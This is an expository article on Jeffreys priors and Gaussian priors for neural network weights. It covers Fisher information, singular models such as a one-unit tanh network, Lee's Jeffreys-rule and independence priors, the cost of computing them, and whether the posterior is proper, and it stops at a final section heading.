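# Jeffreys Priors and Gaussian Priors for Neural Network Weights, and How the Choice Affects Model Selection

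## Priors, evidence and Fisher information

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability distribution an analyst gives to a model's unknown parameters before seeing the data. A neural network's parameters are its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output for each input. A Gaussian prior treats every weight as a draw from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation that the analyst must choose. The Jeffreys prior, named after the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, is calculated from the network's structure by a formula, so it has no standard deviation to choose.

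The choice of prior matters most in model selection, which means deciding which of several networks the data support, and in particular how many hidden units a network should have. Hidden units are the intermediate functions from which a network builds its output. In *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, Sumio Watanabe proved that a prior with positive density everywhere, such as a Gaussian, only slightly penalizes hidden units that the data do not need, while the Jeffreys prior penalizes them in full. He judged positive priors useful for prediction and the Jeffreys prior useful for finding the true size of the network.

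### A network as a probability model

A network with weights w computes a function f(x, w) of its input x. Bayes' theorem needs probabilities, so the analyst adds an assumption about how the observed outputs y scatter around that function. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, assume Gaussian noise of variance one, which for a single output gives

p(y | x, w) = (1/√(2π)) · exp(−(y − f(x, w))² / 2).

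Least-squares training fits this picture already, since the weights with the smallest squared error are also the weights that make the observed outputs most probable. A very small example has one hidden unit and two weights:

f(x) = a · tanh(bx),

with noise of variance one and inputs from a standard normal distribution. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that climbs from −1 to 1, so b sets how steep the unit is and a sets how tall. This one-unit network is a special case of a model that Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, used to study what goes wrong with classical statistics in layered networks.

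Let D stand for n observed pairs of inputs and outputs. The likelihood is the probability of those outputs, taken as a function of the weights:

p(D | w) = p(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, w).

Write φ(w) for the density of the prior. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the distribution of the weights after the data are in:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) φ(w) / p(D).

The denominator is the evidence, which many statisticians call the marginal likelihood:

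p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) φ(w) dw.

It is the likelihood averaged over the prior. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) gives a reading of it as an experiment: draw weights from the prior, let the network with those weights generate a data set, and ask how probable the data actually observed would be. To compare two models M₁ and M₂, a Bayesian takes the ratio of their evidences, the Bayes factor

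B₁₂ = p(D | M₁) / p(D | M₂),

and multiplies it by the odds that M₁ had against M₂ beforehand. With even odds at the start, the model with the larger evidence wins.

In this framework the prior is part of the model. MacKay's *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* treats two networks with the same architecture but different priors as different models, which can be ranked by their evidence like any others.

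### What a prior does to the posterior and to the evidence

A prior shapes the posterior, but its influence usually fades as the sample size n grows. Robert and Rousseau (2018), in *On Bayesian Data Analysis*, state the standard theorem that if the model satisfies certain regularity conditions and the prior density is positive and continuous, then for large n the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting parameter, with a spread that depends on the model and on n. To first order, the posterior therefore does not depend on the prior.

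The prior also sets the evidence, and there its influence need not fade. A model with a single parameter is enough to see this. Take n measurements with unit Gaussian noise around an unknown mean θ. Model M₀ fixes θ at zero. Model M₁ leaves θ free and gives it a Gaussian prior of standard deviation s. The integral has an exact solution, and with ȳ for the average of the measurements the Bayes factor in favour of the free mean is

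B₁₀ = (1 + ns²)^(−1/2) · exp( n²ȳ²s² / (2(1 + ns²)) ).

Suppose that 100 measurements average 0.3, which is three standard errors away from zero.

| Prior width s | Posterior mean of θ | Posterior standard deviation | Bayes factor for the free mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.297 | 0.0995 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.1000 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.1000 | 0.09 |

The prior's width has a negligible effect on the estimate of θ, but it reverses the conclusion about whether θ is zero. The odds are almost nine to one in favour of the free mean under the narrow prior and eleven to one against it under the widest.

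MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, explains that when the posterior has a single sharp peak, the evidence is roughly the likelihood at the best fit times an "Occam factor". For one parameter with a broad prior, this factor is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. In the example, the likelihood is higher at the best fit than at θ = 0 by a factor of e^4.5, about 90. The posterior is 0.1 wide, so the evidence ratio is about 9 with a prior of width 1 and 0.09 with a prior of width 100. Averaging the likelihood over the prior penalizes the free-mean model for values of θ that the prior allowed but the data ruled out, so no separate complexity penalty is needed.

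MacKay illustrates this with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. In one theory, each number is the previous one plus a fixed integer. In the other, each number is a cubic function of the previous one, with fractional coefficients. Both can fit the four numbers perfectly. MacKay lets the starting number and the step be any integer from −50 to 50, which gives the data a probability of about 0.0001 under the additive theory. Under comparable assumptions about the fractions, the cubic theory spreads its probability over so many other sequences that the observed one receives only 2.5 × 10⁻¹². MacKay gives the two theories equal prior probability, so the data favour the additive theory by odds of forty million to one.

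He adds that the details of such assumptions matter less as problems grow. Other statisticians are more concerned about them. *The prior can generally only be understood* (2017) gives an example much like the table, in which raising a prior standard deviation from 100 to 1000 cuts the evidence about tenfold and leaves the posterior essentially unchanged. In a regression example from *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020), widening the prior on a slope from normal(0, 10) to normal(0, 1000) shifts the Bayes factor by a factor of about 100 against the model that contains the slope. *An inferential measure of dependence between two systems using Bayesian model comparison* (2024) makes the general point that the parameter prior influences model comparison at any data size.

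By the formula for B₁₀, once n is large, a prior of width 10 gives one tenth of the evidence that a prior of width 1 gives, and more data do not change this ratio. The selected model can still be the same under both priors. If the true mean differs from zero, the likelihood ratio grows exponentially in n and eventually outweighs the effect of any fixed prior width. If the average stays at 0.3, the model with a free mean is favoured after about 43 measurements with s = 1 and after about 160 with s = 100. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) reports simulations in which wider priors led to more wrong selections and extra data quickly reduced them. How much data is enough depends on the problem and is not known in advance. For a network with many weights and a modest data set, it would be rash to assume that the sample is large enough.

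### Why a flat prior is not neutral

If the prior matters this much, an analyst with no opinion about the weights may want a prior that adds no information, which statisticians call noninformative. Robert and Rousseau think this term is misleading and prefer "reference prior", by which they mean a convention to use when there is no prior information, without claiming that it represents ignorance.

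The obvious candidate is a flat prior, with the same density at every parameter value. Its trouble is that "flat" depends on how one writes the parameter. Robert and Rousseau use the probability p that a coin lands heads. A flat prior on p gives equal probability to equal intervals between 0 and 1. But one can describe the same coin by its log-odds θ = log(p/(1 − p)), which range over the whole real line. When a variable changes, a density picks up the factor |dp/dθ|, which here is p(1 − p), so the flat prior on p becomes

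e^θ / (1 + e^θ)²

in terms of θ. That is a bell-shaped curve. It gives a probability of 0.46 to log-odds between −1 and 1 and only 0.04 to log-odds between 3 and 5, an interval of the same length. Starting from the other side is no better. A prior that is flat in the log-odds from −10 to 10 gives a probability of only 0.22 to coins with p between 0.1 and 0.9, where the prior flat in p gives 0.8. (Over the whole line, a prior flat in the log-odds has an infinite integral and is therefore improper.) Two analysts who both profess to know nothing about the coin would disagree about it before the first toss.

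The same thing happens with weights. If b in the one-unit network has a flat prior from −100 to 100, then |b| exceeds 5 with 95% probability, and when it does, tanh(bx) is within 0.1 of −1 or 1 on more than three quarters of the inputs. This seemingly neutral prior therefore puts most of its probability on a hidden unit that acts like a switch between −1 and 1.

### Fisher information

What the coin example lacks is a measure of distance that belongs to the distributions themselves and not to the label on the axis. The Fisher information provides one. For a single parameter θ it is the expected squared slope of the log-likelihood of one observation,

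I(θ) = E[ (d/dθ log p(y | θ))² ],

where the average runs over observations y that the model generates at that same θ. If the slope is steep, a small change in θ alters the predicted distribution a great deal, and data can detect the change easily.

For a coin, the log-likelihood of heads is log p, with slope 1/p, and the log-likelihood of tails is log(1 − p), with slope −1/(1 − p). Heads come up with probability p and tails with probability 1 − p, so

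I(p) = p · (1/p²) + (1 − p) · (1/(1 − p)²) = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)).

The Fisher information I is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin with p = 0.01, so the same small change in p is easier to detect near 0.01 than near 0.5. For example, the expected log-likelihood ratio per toss is about sixteen times as large when the true probability is 0.01 and the rival hypothesis is 0.02 as when they are 0.50 and 0.51.

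A network has many weights, and the Fisher information becomes a matrix with one row and one column for each:

Iⱼₖ(w) = E[ (∂ log p(y | x, w)/∂wⱼ) · (∂ log p(y | x, w)/∂wₖ) ].

The average now runs over the inputs as well. (Murfet and colleagues average over the true distribution of y instead of the model's; the two versions agree at weights that reproduce the truth.) With Gaussian noise of variance one, the slope of the log-likelihood is the residual y − f times the slope of f. The squared residual averages one, which leaves

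Iⱼₖ(w) = E[ (∂f/∂wⱼ) · (∂f/∂wₖ) ].

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the network's output responds to each weight and how much the responses to different weights overlap. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the determinant of this matrix.

### Regular and singular models

Murfet and colleagues, following Watanabe, call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive-definite, hence invertible, at every parameter. A model that fails either condition is singular. Some papers, such as *The Loss Kernel* (2025), use only the matrix condition.

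The straight line f(x) = w₁ + w₂x is regular. Its derivatives with respect to the two weights are 1 and x, so for standard normal inputs the Fisher information matrix is the identity matrix, whatever the weights. A proof in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) uses the fact that the Fisher information matrix of a linear model is the covariance matrix of its input features, which does not depend on the parameters.

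The one-unit network is singular. If a = 0, the output is zero for every input, and b can take any value without changing it. If b = 0, the output is again zero, and now a is free. On a plane with axes a and b, the zero function therefore occupies both axes, an infinite cross, while almost every other function that the network can compute occupies just two points. Those two points come from a symmetry of tanh, which *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) treats for networks of any width: since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing the signs of both a and b changes nothing. The sign symmetry by itself does little harm, because it only gives the posterior a mirror image. The cross is another matter. The slopes of the network are

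∂f/∂a = tanh(bx) and ∂f/∂b = a · x · (1 − tanh²(bx)).

If either a or b is zero, the slope with respect to the other is zero for every input. The Fisher information matrix then has a row of zeros, so it has no inverse.

Watanabe showed that, in general, the Fisher information matrix of a network with one hidden layer has no inverse exactly where a network with fewer hidden units could compute the same function. For the one-unit network, the smaller network has no hidden units and can compute only zero. In networks of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, Murfet and colleagues find that the matrix has no inverse at any nontrivial weights, because doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the function unchanged. In a 2022 review, *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, Watanabe counts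 almost all models that extract hidden structure as singular, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) applies the term to realistic models generally.

A model can be singular because of how it is parameterized, not only because of the functions it contains. Watanabe and Amari point out that a linear model becomes singular when each weight is replaced by a product of two factors, one of which is shared by all the weights. In the simplest case, f(x) = abx describes the same straight lines through the origin as f(x) = wx. The one-weight version is regular, but in the two-weight version the parameters that give the zero function form the same cross as in the one-unit network.

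The theorem that the prior's influence on the posterior vanishes as data accumulate assumes a regular model, and the one-unit network is not regular. Its weights (a, b) = (0, 5) and (0, 1) give identical predictions, so their likelihoods are equal for every possible data set. The ratio of their posterior densities therefore equals the ratio of their prior densities, however many observations are made.

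## Computing the Jeffreys prior of a network

The two analysts who disagreed about the coin each spread probability evenly over a scale of their own choosing. Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, published a rule whose result does not depend on the scale. In terms of the Fisher information matrix I(w), the rule is

φ_J(w) ∝ √det I(w).

With a single parameter θ, the matrix is one number and the prior is proportional to √I(θ).

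### The invariance proof

Suppose an analyst replaces the weights w by new parameters u through a smooth one-to-one change of variables. Let A be the matrix of derivatives ∂wⱼ/∂uₖ. By the chain rule, the slopes of the log-likelihood with respect to u are Aᵀ times the slopes with respect to w. The Fisher matrix averages products of two slopes, so it gains a factor on each side:

I_u = Aᵀ I_w A.

Determinants multiply, which gives det I_u = (det A)² · det I_w and hence

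√det I_u = |det A| · √det I_w.

Any probability density is also multiplied by |det A| under this change of variables, so applying the rule directly to u gives the same prior as applying it to w and then converting to u.

For the coin, I(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), and the normalised prior is

φ_J(p) = 1 / (π√(p(1 − p))),

the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. In terms of the log-odds, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), so the rule gives a density proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Converting the Beta density gives the same thing, since p(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p)). The Jeffreys prior puts a probability of 0.59 on coins with p between 0.1 and 0.9, which lies between the 0.8 of the prior flat in p and the 0.22 of the prior flat in the log-odds. After h heads in n tosses the posterior mean is (h + ½)/(n + 1), as if the analyst had already seen half a head and half a tail.

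The proof needs the change of variables to be one-to-one. The straight line f(x) = wx has a flat Jeffreys prior. Written as f(x) = abx, with standard normal inputs, it has a Fisher matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), whose determinant is zero for every a and b, so the rule gives no prior. ReLU networks have the same defect because of the rescaling described earlier. Computing a Jeffreys prior for them requires first removing the redundancy, for instance by fixing the size of each unit's incoming weights. Tanh and logistic units do not allow this rescaling. If the inputs are varied enough, the Fisher determinant of a network of these units is zero only on special sets, such as the cross in the one-unit network.

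### Three arguments for the rule

Jeffreys relied mainly on invariance to justify his prior. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, find hardly any other motivation in his book, where the Fisher information appears as an approximation to two measures of distance between distributions. Balasubramanian, in *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions*, objects that invariance is too weak to single out one prior. For example, the coin's Jeffreys density multiplied by the coin's entropy is also invariant, because entropy depends on the distribution and not on the scale. Invariance therefore justifies the Jeffreys prior only to someone who already accepts the Fisher information as the right measure of distance.

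Balasubramanian gives a reason to accept it. He wants equal prior probability for all distributions that data can tell apart, and so has to count them. Take two nearby parameters θ and θ + Δ, and N observations from one of them. A result in hypothesis testing, Stein's lemma, states that if one holds the probability of one kind of error below a fixed level, the best achievable probability of the other kind shrinks roughly like exp(−N·D). Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, the expected log-likelihood ratio per observation. The two are hard to tell apart as long as N·D stays below some small constant κ. For small Δ,

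D ≈ ½ Δᵀ I(θ) Δ,

so the parameters that are hard to distinguish from θ fill an ellipsoid with a volume proportional to (κ/N)^(d/2) / √det I(θ), where d is the number of parameters. Where the ellipsoids are small, more of them fit into a given region. Giving each one the same probability produces a density proportional to √det I(θ), the Jeffreys prior. A short interval of p near 0.01, for example, holds about five times as many distinguishable coins as an interval of the same length near 0.5.

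Bernardo (2009), in *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"*, traces this interpretation of the prior to Dennis Lindley in 1961. The construction assumes a large N, and Balasubramanian restricts it to models whose Fisher determinant is nowhere zero. This excludes the one-unit network, whose determinant is zero on the cross.

The remaining argument comes from information theory. In 1979 José Bernardo proposed the reference prior, which *The formal definition of reference priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) describes as maximising the missing information about the parameter. The missing information is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior as the number of repetitions of the experiment grows without limit.

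A heuristic calculation shows why the answer is the Jeffreys prior. The expected information is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior. With many observations, the posterior is close to a normal distribution with covariance matrix (n I(w))⁻¹, and the entropy of a normal distribution depends only on the determinant of its covariance. Substituting it gives

expected information ≈ (d/2) log(n/(2πe)) + log V − D(φ‖φ_J), with V = ∫ √det I(w) dw.

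Only the last term, the divergence of the prior φ from the Jeffreys prior, depends on φ. It is zero when the two priors agree and positive otherwise. Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved a theorem of this form. In *High dimensional reference priors*, Clarke and Ghosal credit Ibragimov and Hasminsky with establishing the asymptotic result in 1973, before the term "reference prior" existed.

For the coin, the gain is modest. By this formula, 1000 tosses give about 4.6 bits of information on average under the Jeffreys prior and 4.4 bits under the prior flat in p. The gap stays at 0.2 bits as the number of tosses grows.

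*From Bayesian Asymptotics to General Large-Scale MIMO Capacity* (Yang and Combes, 2025) uses the theorem to design signals for receivers with many antennas. According to the paper, the theorem requires the parameterization to be smooth and different parameters to give different distributions. A singular network violates the second condition, so the theorem does not cover it as it stands. The theorem also assumes the limit of unlimited data, and with limited data the prior that maximises the expected information can look quite different.

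### Trouble with several parameters

Bernardo reports that Jeffreys' rule is the standard objective choice of prior for regular models with one parameter, and that several independent arguments support it. With more parameters, the rule has performed poorly, and Jeffreys himself often departed from it.

The normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ shows the difficulty. The Jeffreys prior is flat for μ alone and 1/σ for σ alone. For the two jointly, the Fisher matrix has 1/σ² and 2/σ² on its diagonal, so the rule gives 1/σ². Jeffreys preferred the product of the separate priors, 1/σ. With m groups of measurements that have different means but the same σ, the joint rule gives 1/σ^(m+1). Robert, Chopin and Rousseau call this unacceptable, because the estimate of σ gets further from the true value as m increases. With two measurements per group, the posterior for the variance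 concentrates at half the true value as m becomes large.

A reference prior avoids this by ranking the parameters. The analyst chooses a quantity of interest and maximises the missing information in steps, whereas the Jeffreys rule corresponds to maximising it for all parameters jointly. The resulting prior can depend on the quantity chosen. In the normal model, choosing either μ or σ gives the prior 1/σ, but Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, note that choosing the ratio μ/σ gives a different one.

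The same three statisticians write in *Overall Objective Priors* (2015) that they know of no problem with several parameters in which they would recommend the joint Jeffreys rule. One of their examples has 1000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. The Jeffreys prior adds half an observation to each category, so the two categories that contain all the data have a combined posterior probability of 4/503, or 0.008. A prior that adds a thousandth of an observation to each category gives them about 0.75. In another example, with many normal means, the Jeffreys prior is flat, and the posterior for the average squared mean concentrates on a value that is too high by 2.

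This criticism applies fully to networks because they have many parameters. The remedy is harder to apply to them because nobody fits a network to learn the value of a particular weight, and the weights have no natural ranking. Berger and colleagues themselves list prediction among the tasks that call for a single overall prior.

### The Fisher matrix of a regression network

Let a network have d weights, n known inputs x₁, …, xₙ and Gaussian noise of variance σ². Collect the derivatives of its outputs in a matrix J with n rows and d columns:

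Jᵢⱼ = ∂f(xᵢ, w)/∂wⱼ.

Applied to n observations with noise variance σ², the earlier derivation for variance one gives

I(w) = JᵀJ / σ².

If σ is known, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to √det(JᵀJ), which equals the product of the singular values of J. This product is the factor by which the network scales the volume of a small box of weights when it maps them to the n outputs. Dividing JᵀJ by n gives an average over the observed inputs, which approaches the average over the input distribution as n grows.

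Lee, in *Priors for Neural Networks*, worked out the matrix for a network with r inputs and one hidden layer of k logistic units. The network is

f(x) = β₀ + β₁Γ₁(x) + … + βₖΓₖ(x),

Γⱼ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γⱼ₀ − γⱼ₁x₁ − … − γⱼᵣxᵣ)).

Lee also treats the noise as unknown and describes it by its precision τ = 1/σ². The derivative of the output with respect to βⱼ is Γⱼ, and the derivative with respect to γⱼₕ is βⱼxₕΓⱼ(1 − Γⱼ), with x₀ = 1. Write Γ for the matrix that holds the first kind of derivative at all n inputs, including a column of ones for β₀, and G for the matrix that holds the second kind. The Fisher matrix then has these blocks:

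| | γ | β | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **γ** | τGᵀG | τGᵀΓ | 0 |
| **β** | τΓᵀG | τΓᵀΓ | 0 |
| **τ** | 0 | 0 | n/(2τ²) |

The square root of its determinant is what Lee calls the Jeffreys-rule prior:

P_J ∝ τ^(((r+2)k − 1)/2) · √det M,

where M consists of the four blocks for γ and β without the factor τ.

Lee found the large power of τ strange. A network with five inputs and ten hidden units has 71 weights, and its Jeffreys-rule prior grows like τ^34.5. This prior has an extra factor of τ^35.5 compared with the usual prior for a precision, 1/τ. Since 71 observations with zero residuals would contribute the same factor to the likelihood, the prior favours low noise as strongly as one perfectly fitted observation per weight would. The same problem arises in the example of the m groups, with means in place of weights.

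Jeffreys had met this difficulty in simpler models and had argued for treating different classes of parameters separately. Lee therefore thought that he would probably have recommended what Lee calls the independence Jeffreys prior. To obtain it, one applies the rule to γ, β and τ in turn, holds the other two fixed each time, and multiplies the results. With γ fixed, the network is linear in β, so β has a flat prior. The precision has the prior 1/τ. When γ varies and β is fixed, the factors βⱼ in G are constants and drop out, leaving

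P_IJ ∝ (1/τ) · √det(FᵀF),

where F is G without the factors βⱼ. Lee notes that neither prior can be normalised.

Another difference between the two priors matters more for model selection. Each βⱼ multiplies r + 1 columns of G, so the Jeffreys-rule prior contains the factor |βⱼ|^(r+1) for every hidden unit. Its density is zero wherever a unit has an output weight of zero and contributes nothing. The independence prior does not depend on β, so it gives such networks positive density unless det(FᵀF) is zero.

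### The one-unit network

For f(x) = a·tanh(bx), with unit noise and standard normal inputs, the determinant of the Fisher matrix is

det I = a² · ( E[u²]·E[v²] − E[uv]² ), with u = tanh(bx) and v = x(1 − tanh²(bx)).

When b is small, the Taylor series of tanh gives u ≈ bx − b³x³/3 and v ≈ x − b²x³. To leading order both are multiples of x, and two multiples of the same function give a determinant of zero. What survives comes from the difference between them. Subtracting b times v from u leaves the determinant unchanged and gives

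u − bv ≈ (2/3)b³x³.

The expression in brackets is therefore about (4/9)b⁶ · (E[x⁶]·E[x²] − E[x⁴]²). For a standard normal variable the second, fourth and sixth moments are 1, 3 and 15, so the moments contribute 15 − 9 = 6, and

det I ≈ (8/3) a² b⁶.

For small b, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to |a|·|b|³. It is zero when a = 0 or b = 0, where the hidden unit contributes nothing to the network's output.

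The approximation is good only very close to b = 0, because the next term multiplies the determinant by 1 − 16b², which is already a 4% correction at b = 0.05. For larger b, one can compute the averages numerically. The formula for the dependence on a is exact at every b, so we only need to tabulate the density at a = 1. The last column gives the prior from Lee's independence recipe for the same network, with a and b in separate classes. That prior is flat in a and proportional to √E[v²] in b.

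| \|b\| | Jeffreys-rule prior at a = 1 | Independence prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.328 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.137 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

(Neither column is normalised, so only comparisons within a column have meaning.)

The Jeffreys-rule prior peaks near |b| = 1.1 and then falls off like |b|^(−3/2). This decline is slow enough that, at any fixed nonzero a, a little over half of the probability lies at |b| > 5, where the unit is steep and acts much like a switch. That is far less than the 95% under the flat prior from −100 to 100. The density also grows without limit as |a| increases, so the prior gives more weight to units with a large effect on the output.

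The independence prior has its highest density at b = 0, where the Jeffreys-rule prior is zero, and its density does not depend on a. An analyst who adopts it to get a better-behaved noise term therefore loses the Jeffreys-rule prior's zeros at a = 0 and b = 0. Anyone who reports a "Jeffreys prior" for a network should state which of the two it is.

### Dependence on the inputs

The prior depends on the distribution of inputs, because the calculation uses the moments of x. In the extreme case where every input is −1 or 1, the output is ±a·tanh(b). The data can then determine only the product a·tanh(b), so the determinant is zero for all a and b.

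The prior also depends on the spread of the inputs, peaking near |b| = 1.1/v when they have standard deviation v. This is desirable when v changes only because the units do, for instance from metres to centimetres, since the meaning of b changes along with x. It is harder to defend when an experimenter keeps the units but samples a wider range, because the prior for the function's slope moves even though the function is the same.

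This problem occurs in a simpler form with the coin. If the experimenter fixes the number of tosses, the prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2). If the experimenter instead tosses until the r-th head, the expected number of tosses is r/p, the Fisher information becomes r/(p²(1 − p)), and the rule gives 1/(p√(1 − p)). *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) lists both priors. If ten tosses produce three heads, the last on the tenth toss, the posterior mean of p is 0.318 under the first design and 0.286 under the second, although the likelihoods are proportional.

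Some Bayesians consider this a plain mistake. A second *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2009), by a former student of Jeffreys, argues that Jeffreys regarded a chance as something real, and that ignorance of it should not depend on how one plans to study it. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) also observes that such priors come from the measurement procedure and not from thought about the parameter, but does not object to this.

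In regression, there is an argument for letting the prior depend on the inputs. Bergsma (2018), in *Regression with I-priors*, splits any candidate function, within a suitable space of functions, into a part that the observed inputs determine and a remainder that is zero at all of them. The data carry no information about the remainder, so nothing can be inferred about it without real prior knowledge that links the two parts. Bergsma concludes that any objective prior must depend on the inputs. This is persuasive if the Jeffreys prior is a convention for analysing a particular data set. It does not help an analyst who wants the prior to express a belief about the function, because that belief would have to change every time someone measured at a new x. Because the Jeffreys prior depends on the inputs, the priors of networks compared in model selection should be computed from the same inputs.

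### The cost of the determinant

A Gaussian prior density takes about d operations to evaluate, one for each weight. The Jeffreys prior requires the determinant of the d × d matrix JᵀJ, which takes on the order of d³ operations, plus on the order of nd² to form the matrix. For Lee's network with 71 weights, the determinant takes about a hundred thousand operations, which is trivial. With a million weights, the matrix has 10¹² entries and fills four terabytes in single precision, and the standard factorisation needs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. The matrix also changes with the weights, so a program that samples from the posterior has to repeat the calculation at every step. These requirements rule out the exact Jeffreys prior for large networks.

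Hayden, Alemi and colleagues (2017), in *Jeffrey's prior sampling of deep sigmoidal networks*, kept the matrix in the determinant small by sampling hidden-layer activity instead of weights. They trained networks to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits, froze all the weights, and then varied the activity of the top hidden layer, a list of 10 numbers in one network and 30 in two others. The trained network turns each list into an image of 784 pixels, so J has 784 rows and only 10 or 30 columns, although the larger networks have more than a million weights. The resulting distribution is a Jeffreys prior over the images that a trained network can produce, not over its weights, and it has no direct bearing on how many hidden units a network should have.

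Hayden and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample from the Jeffreys prior, which gives equal weight to distinguishable outputs. The density was the product of the singular values of J. The set of possible images was close to a ball, with its width shrinking from one direction to the next by a factor of only 1.17 in the smallest network and 1.03 in the larger ones. Models in other sciences, by contrast, often produce a set of outputs shaped like a ribbon, long in a few directions and very thin in the rest. The samples lay deep inside the ball and did not look like digits, while reconstructions of real digits lay near its edge. In one of the 30-dimensional networks, the samples reached about two thirds of the way from the center to the digits, and the region within that distance holds roughly five millionths of the total volume.

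Hayden and colleagues offer two explanations. Either the network wastes most of its capacity on images nobody would draw, or the Jeffreys prior is biased towards uninteresting regions. They add that most pixels in handwritten digits are pure black or pure white, the extreme values these networks can output, and that this alone places real digits near the boundary.

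## Checking whether the prior and the posterior can be normalised

Lee's two Jeffreys priors for a logistic network are both improper. Their integrals are infinite, so no constant can scale them to total probability one. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* gives the usual defence, which is that an improper prior is acceptable as long as the posterior is proper, meaning that

∫ p(D | w) φ(w) dw

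is finite. Any constant in front of the prior then cancels when Bayes' theorem divides by this integral. In the earlier example, 100 measurements averaged 0.3. With a flat prior on the mean, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, practically the same as under a Gaussian prior of width 10.

This defence applies only to estimation. The constant does not cancel from the evidence, and the *Primer* warns that improper priors interfere with Bayes factors. For neural networks, a problem arises even before model comparison, because the integral above can be infinite even with plenty of data.

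### Logistic regression as a benchmark

Logistic regression is a network without hidden units. It gives observation i a probability pᵢ of success, with log-odds ηᵢ that are a linear function of the inputs. Let X be the matrix with one row of inputs for each of n observations and one column for each of d coefficients. The Jeffreys prior is

φ_J ∝ √det(XᵀWX),

where W is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If X has full rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others, this prior is proper.

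The proof uses the Cauchy–Binet formula to write the determinant as a sum of squares, one for each way of picking d of the n observations. The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so each term can be bounded separately. Changing variables from the d coefficients to the log-odds of the d chosen observations turns the integral of each term into a product of d integrals of √(p(1 − p)) over the log-odds, each equal to π. The whole integral is therefore at most π^d times the number of ways to pick d observations.

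Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, credit earlier work on this question to Ibrahim and Laud (1991) and Chen and others (2008). Chen, Ibrahim and Kim (2008), in *Objective Bayesian Variable Selection for Binomial Regression Models with Jeffreys's Prior*, use the Jeffreys prior to choose the inputs for a binomial regression model. Kosmidis and Firth add that, for a full-rank X, the determinant is largest when all coefficients are zero and falls to zero as any of them goes to infinity.

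That decline matters in practice. Kosmidis and Firth rate basketball teams from 262 games in which the Philadelphia 76ers lost all 17 they played. The likelihood keeps rising as Philadelphia's rating falls, so the maximum likelihood estimate is minus infinity. Standard software reported a rating of −19.24 with a standard error of 844.97 and gave no warning. A flat prior would make the posterior improper, because the likelihood does not approach zero as the rating goes to minus infinity. Penalising the likelihood with the Jeffreys prior makes the estimate and its standard error finite.

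### How a flat prior fails on a network

*A Noninformative Prior for Neural Networks* proposed a flat prior on all the weights of a network with one hidden layer, and a prior of 1/σ² on the noise variance. Lee argued that nobody can interpret the weights well enough to hold beliefs about them. He fitted a network with two hidden units to measurements of the force on a motorcyclist's head in a crash. The two units' curves were about a hundred times larger than the data and nearly cancelled. A prior that favours small weights would have ruled out that fit.

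Lee found that the posterior can fail in two ways. The one-unit network f(x) = a·tanh(bx), with noise of variance one, shows both. For a fixed b, the network is linear in a, so the integral over a under a flat prior has an exact solution:

∫ exp(−½ Σ(yᵢ − a·tᵢ)²) da = √(2π/T) · exp(−R/2).

Here tᵢ = tanh(bxᵢ), T is the sum of the tᵢ², and R is the smallest sum of squared residuals over all values of a, with b held fixed.

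Near b = 0, tᵢ is close to bxᵢ, so √T is proportional to |b| and the result behaves like 1/|b|. The integral of 1/|b| down to zero is infinite, because values of b between 0.001 and 0.01 contribute as much as values between 0.01 and 0.1, and the same is true of every smaller tenfold range. This divergence comes from networks with a tiny b and a huge a, whose graphs are almost exactly straight lines. As |b| grows, every tᵢ tends to −1 or 1 (unless xᵢ is zero), and the result tends to a positive constant, whose integral over an unbounded range is also infinite.

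In a larger network, the trouble near b = 0 becomes linear dependence among the hidden units and the intercept. If two hidden units have the same outputs at every data point, the data determine only the sum of their output weights, and the difference can be anything. A unit with zero slope is constant, so it duplicates the intercept β₀ in the same way. Lee uses step-function units to explain the problem. Two steps between the same neighbouring data points are indistinguishable, and a step to the left of all the data can move any distance further left without changing the fit.

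The problem at large |b| also arises for a logistic unit, which turns into a step function as its two input weights γ₀ and γ₁ go to infinity in a fixed ratio. The weights that put the step between two given data points fill a wedge of infinite area, and the likelihood is almost constant far out in that wedge.

### Lee's bounds and his proof

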